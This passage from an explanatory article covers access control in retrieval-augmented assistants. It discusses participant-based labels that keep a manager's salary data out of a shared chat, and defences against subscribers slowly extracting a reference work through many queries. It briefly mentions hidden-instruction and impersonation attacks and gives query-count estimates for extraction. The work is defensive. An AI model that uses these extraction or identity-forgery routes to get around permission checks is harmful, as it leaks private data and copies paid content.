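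The recall results are better evidence of whether the rule is usable. With labels, recall of permitted facts in the top five results was 0.30 higher than with unrestricted search, because facts about other people no longer took up places. The simulated histories deliberately included such competing facts, so the gain may be smaller in practice. The tests also assumed that the messaging service identified everyone correctly, and a forged identity would defeat the labels.

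### The team's thread, redesigned

The manager's thread can now work differently from turn 1. The application stores the salary table with its three permitted readers and labels the first four turns as the manager's alone. When the colleague joins, the list of participants changes, and so does the text that the application may send:

| Turn | Participants | Text the model may receive |
|---|---|---|
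| 1–4 | Manager | System prompt, salary table and earlier turns |
| 5 | Manager and colleague | System prompt, new message and documents both may read |
| 6 onwards | Manager and colleague | The same, plus turns since the colleague joined |
| After the colleague leaves | Manager | All of the above, including the salary table if it hasn't expired |

At turn 5 the context shrinks from 15,500 tokens to 3,500, before any search results are added. The application also hides the first four turns from the colleague's screen. If the colleague asks for the earlier document, the model has nothing to copy, even if they ask again or complain. If they ask about pay, the application searches only documents that both people may read, so it might return the handbook's pay bands.

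This also closes the other routes. The manager's turn 4 question about the five highest salaries and its reply are gone, no summary includes the figures, and a search at turn 40 can't retrieve them. A permission check on documents still can't prevent the manager from typing a salary into the thread.

Developers mostly have to build their own controls over which documents enter the prompt. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation paper, describes an assistant that uses a finance chief's access to answer questions in a shared channel. The paper warns that the assistant may disclose salaries and that there is no standard way to limit it to the permissions all the channel's members share. Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, recommends working out those shared permissions before retrieval and giving the assistant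 credentials limited to them.

The advice is sound, though Kolhe works for Okta, which sells software for managing such permissions. The four vulnerabilities in Kolhe's article involve hidden instructions or impersonation, so they provide little evidence of how often ordinary shared chats leak.

The team loses some convenience. The manager has to open a private thread to discuss salaries with the model, because the colleague would read the reply in the shared one. The colleague misses all four early turns, including any harmless ones, since any of the replies might draw on the table. Under Liu's rule, even a director who is allowed to read the table would miss those turns, since only the manager was present. Liu accepts this overblocking to avoid having to guess.

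The manager can release a particular item, such as the agreed budget total. In Liu's later design, a release applies only to that item and the people named, not to summaries made from it. But the manager still has to notice if the total reveals somebody's pay.

Larger groups lose more. If five people could each read 60% of the company's documents, and their permissions were independent, all five could read only about 8% of them:

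$$0.6^5\approx0.08$$

Permissions within a real team overlap more than that, but a chat with many members may still be left with little beyond the handbook.

### Subscribers who copy what they may read

Permission checks can't stop a subscriber from copying a reference work piece by piece, because the subscriber has a right to every passage the search returns. The publisher objects to the total amount copied, which no single check measures. Xu and colleagues found that only two of 56 defence papers dealt with attacks whose effect builds up over many queries.

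SEAL-Tag tracks evidence across a series of queries to limit what someone can piece together. DP-SynRAG replaces the collection with a synthetic version that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record. A synthetic version may suit a hospital that wants to share general patterns, but not a publisher whose customers pay for the real text.

Smaller excerpts and rate limits make copying slower. If a collection has *T* tokens and each query returns at most *k* excerpts of *s* tokens, copying all of it takes at least

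$$Q=\frac{T}{k\,s}$$

queries. For a work of three million tokens, ten excerpts of 800 tokens give a minimum of 375 queries. Three excerpts of 200 tokens raise it to 5,000. With a limit of 50 queries a day, the minimum time rises from eight days to 100. Repeated results would make the real time longer, but ten subscribers working together could divide it by ten. Honest users also pay for the change, since a short excerpt may leave out the exception that follows a rule.

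To monitor for gradual extraction, the application can use data it already has to track what share of the collection's chunks it has sent to each account. This works even if every question looks ordinary. With 3,750 chunks of 800 tokens, an alarm at 10% would go off after 38 queries that each returned ten new chunks. A tax adviser who keeps returning to the same few chapters would take much longer to trigger it, but a diligent researcher might do so quickly, so a person should review the account before suspending it.

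The record also has to cover the whole subscription, because a monthly count would miss someone who copies a little each month. Xu and colleagues want researchers to report what fraction of a collection an attacker recovers and how many queries it takes. Publishers could use the same two numbers to set their limits.

A stricter system can stop retrieving a document after it has been used too often. Liu and colleagues describe Private-RAG (Wu and colleagues, 2025), which gives each document a privacy budget and permanently removes it from retrieval when the budget runs out. That may be acceptable for patient records, but in a reference work the most popular entries would disappear first. A publisher will therefore probably have to tolerate some slow copying and rely on the subscription contract to deal with it.
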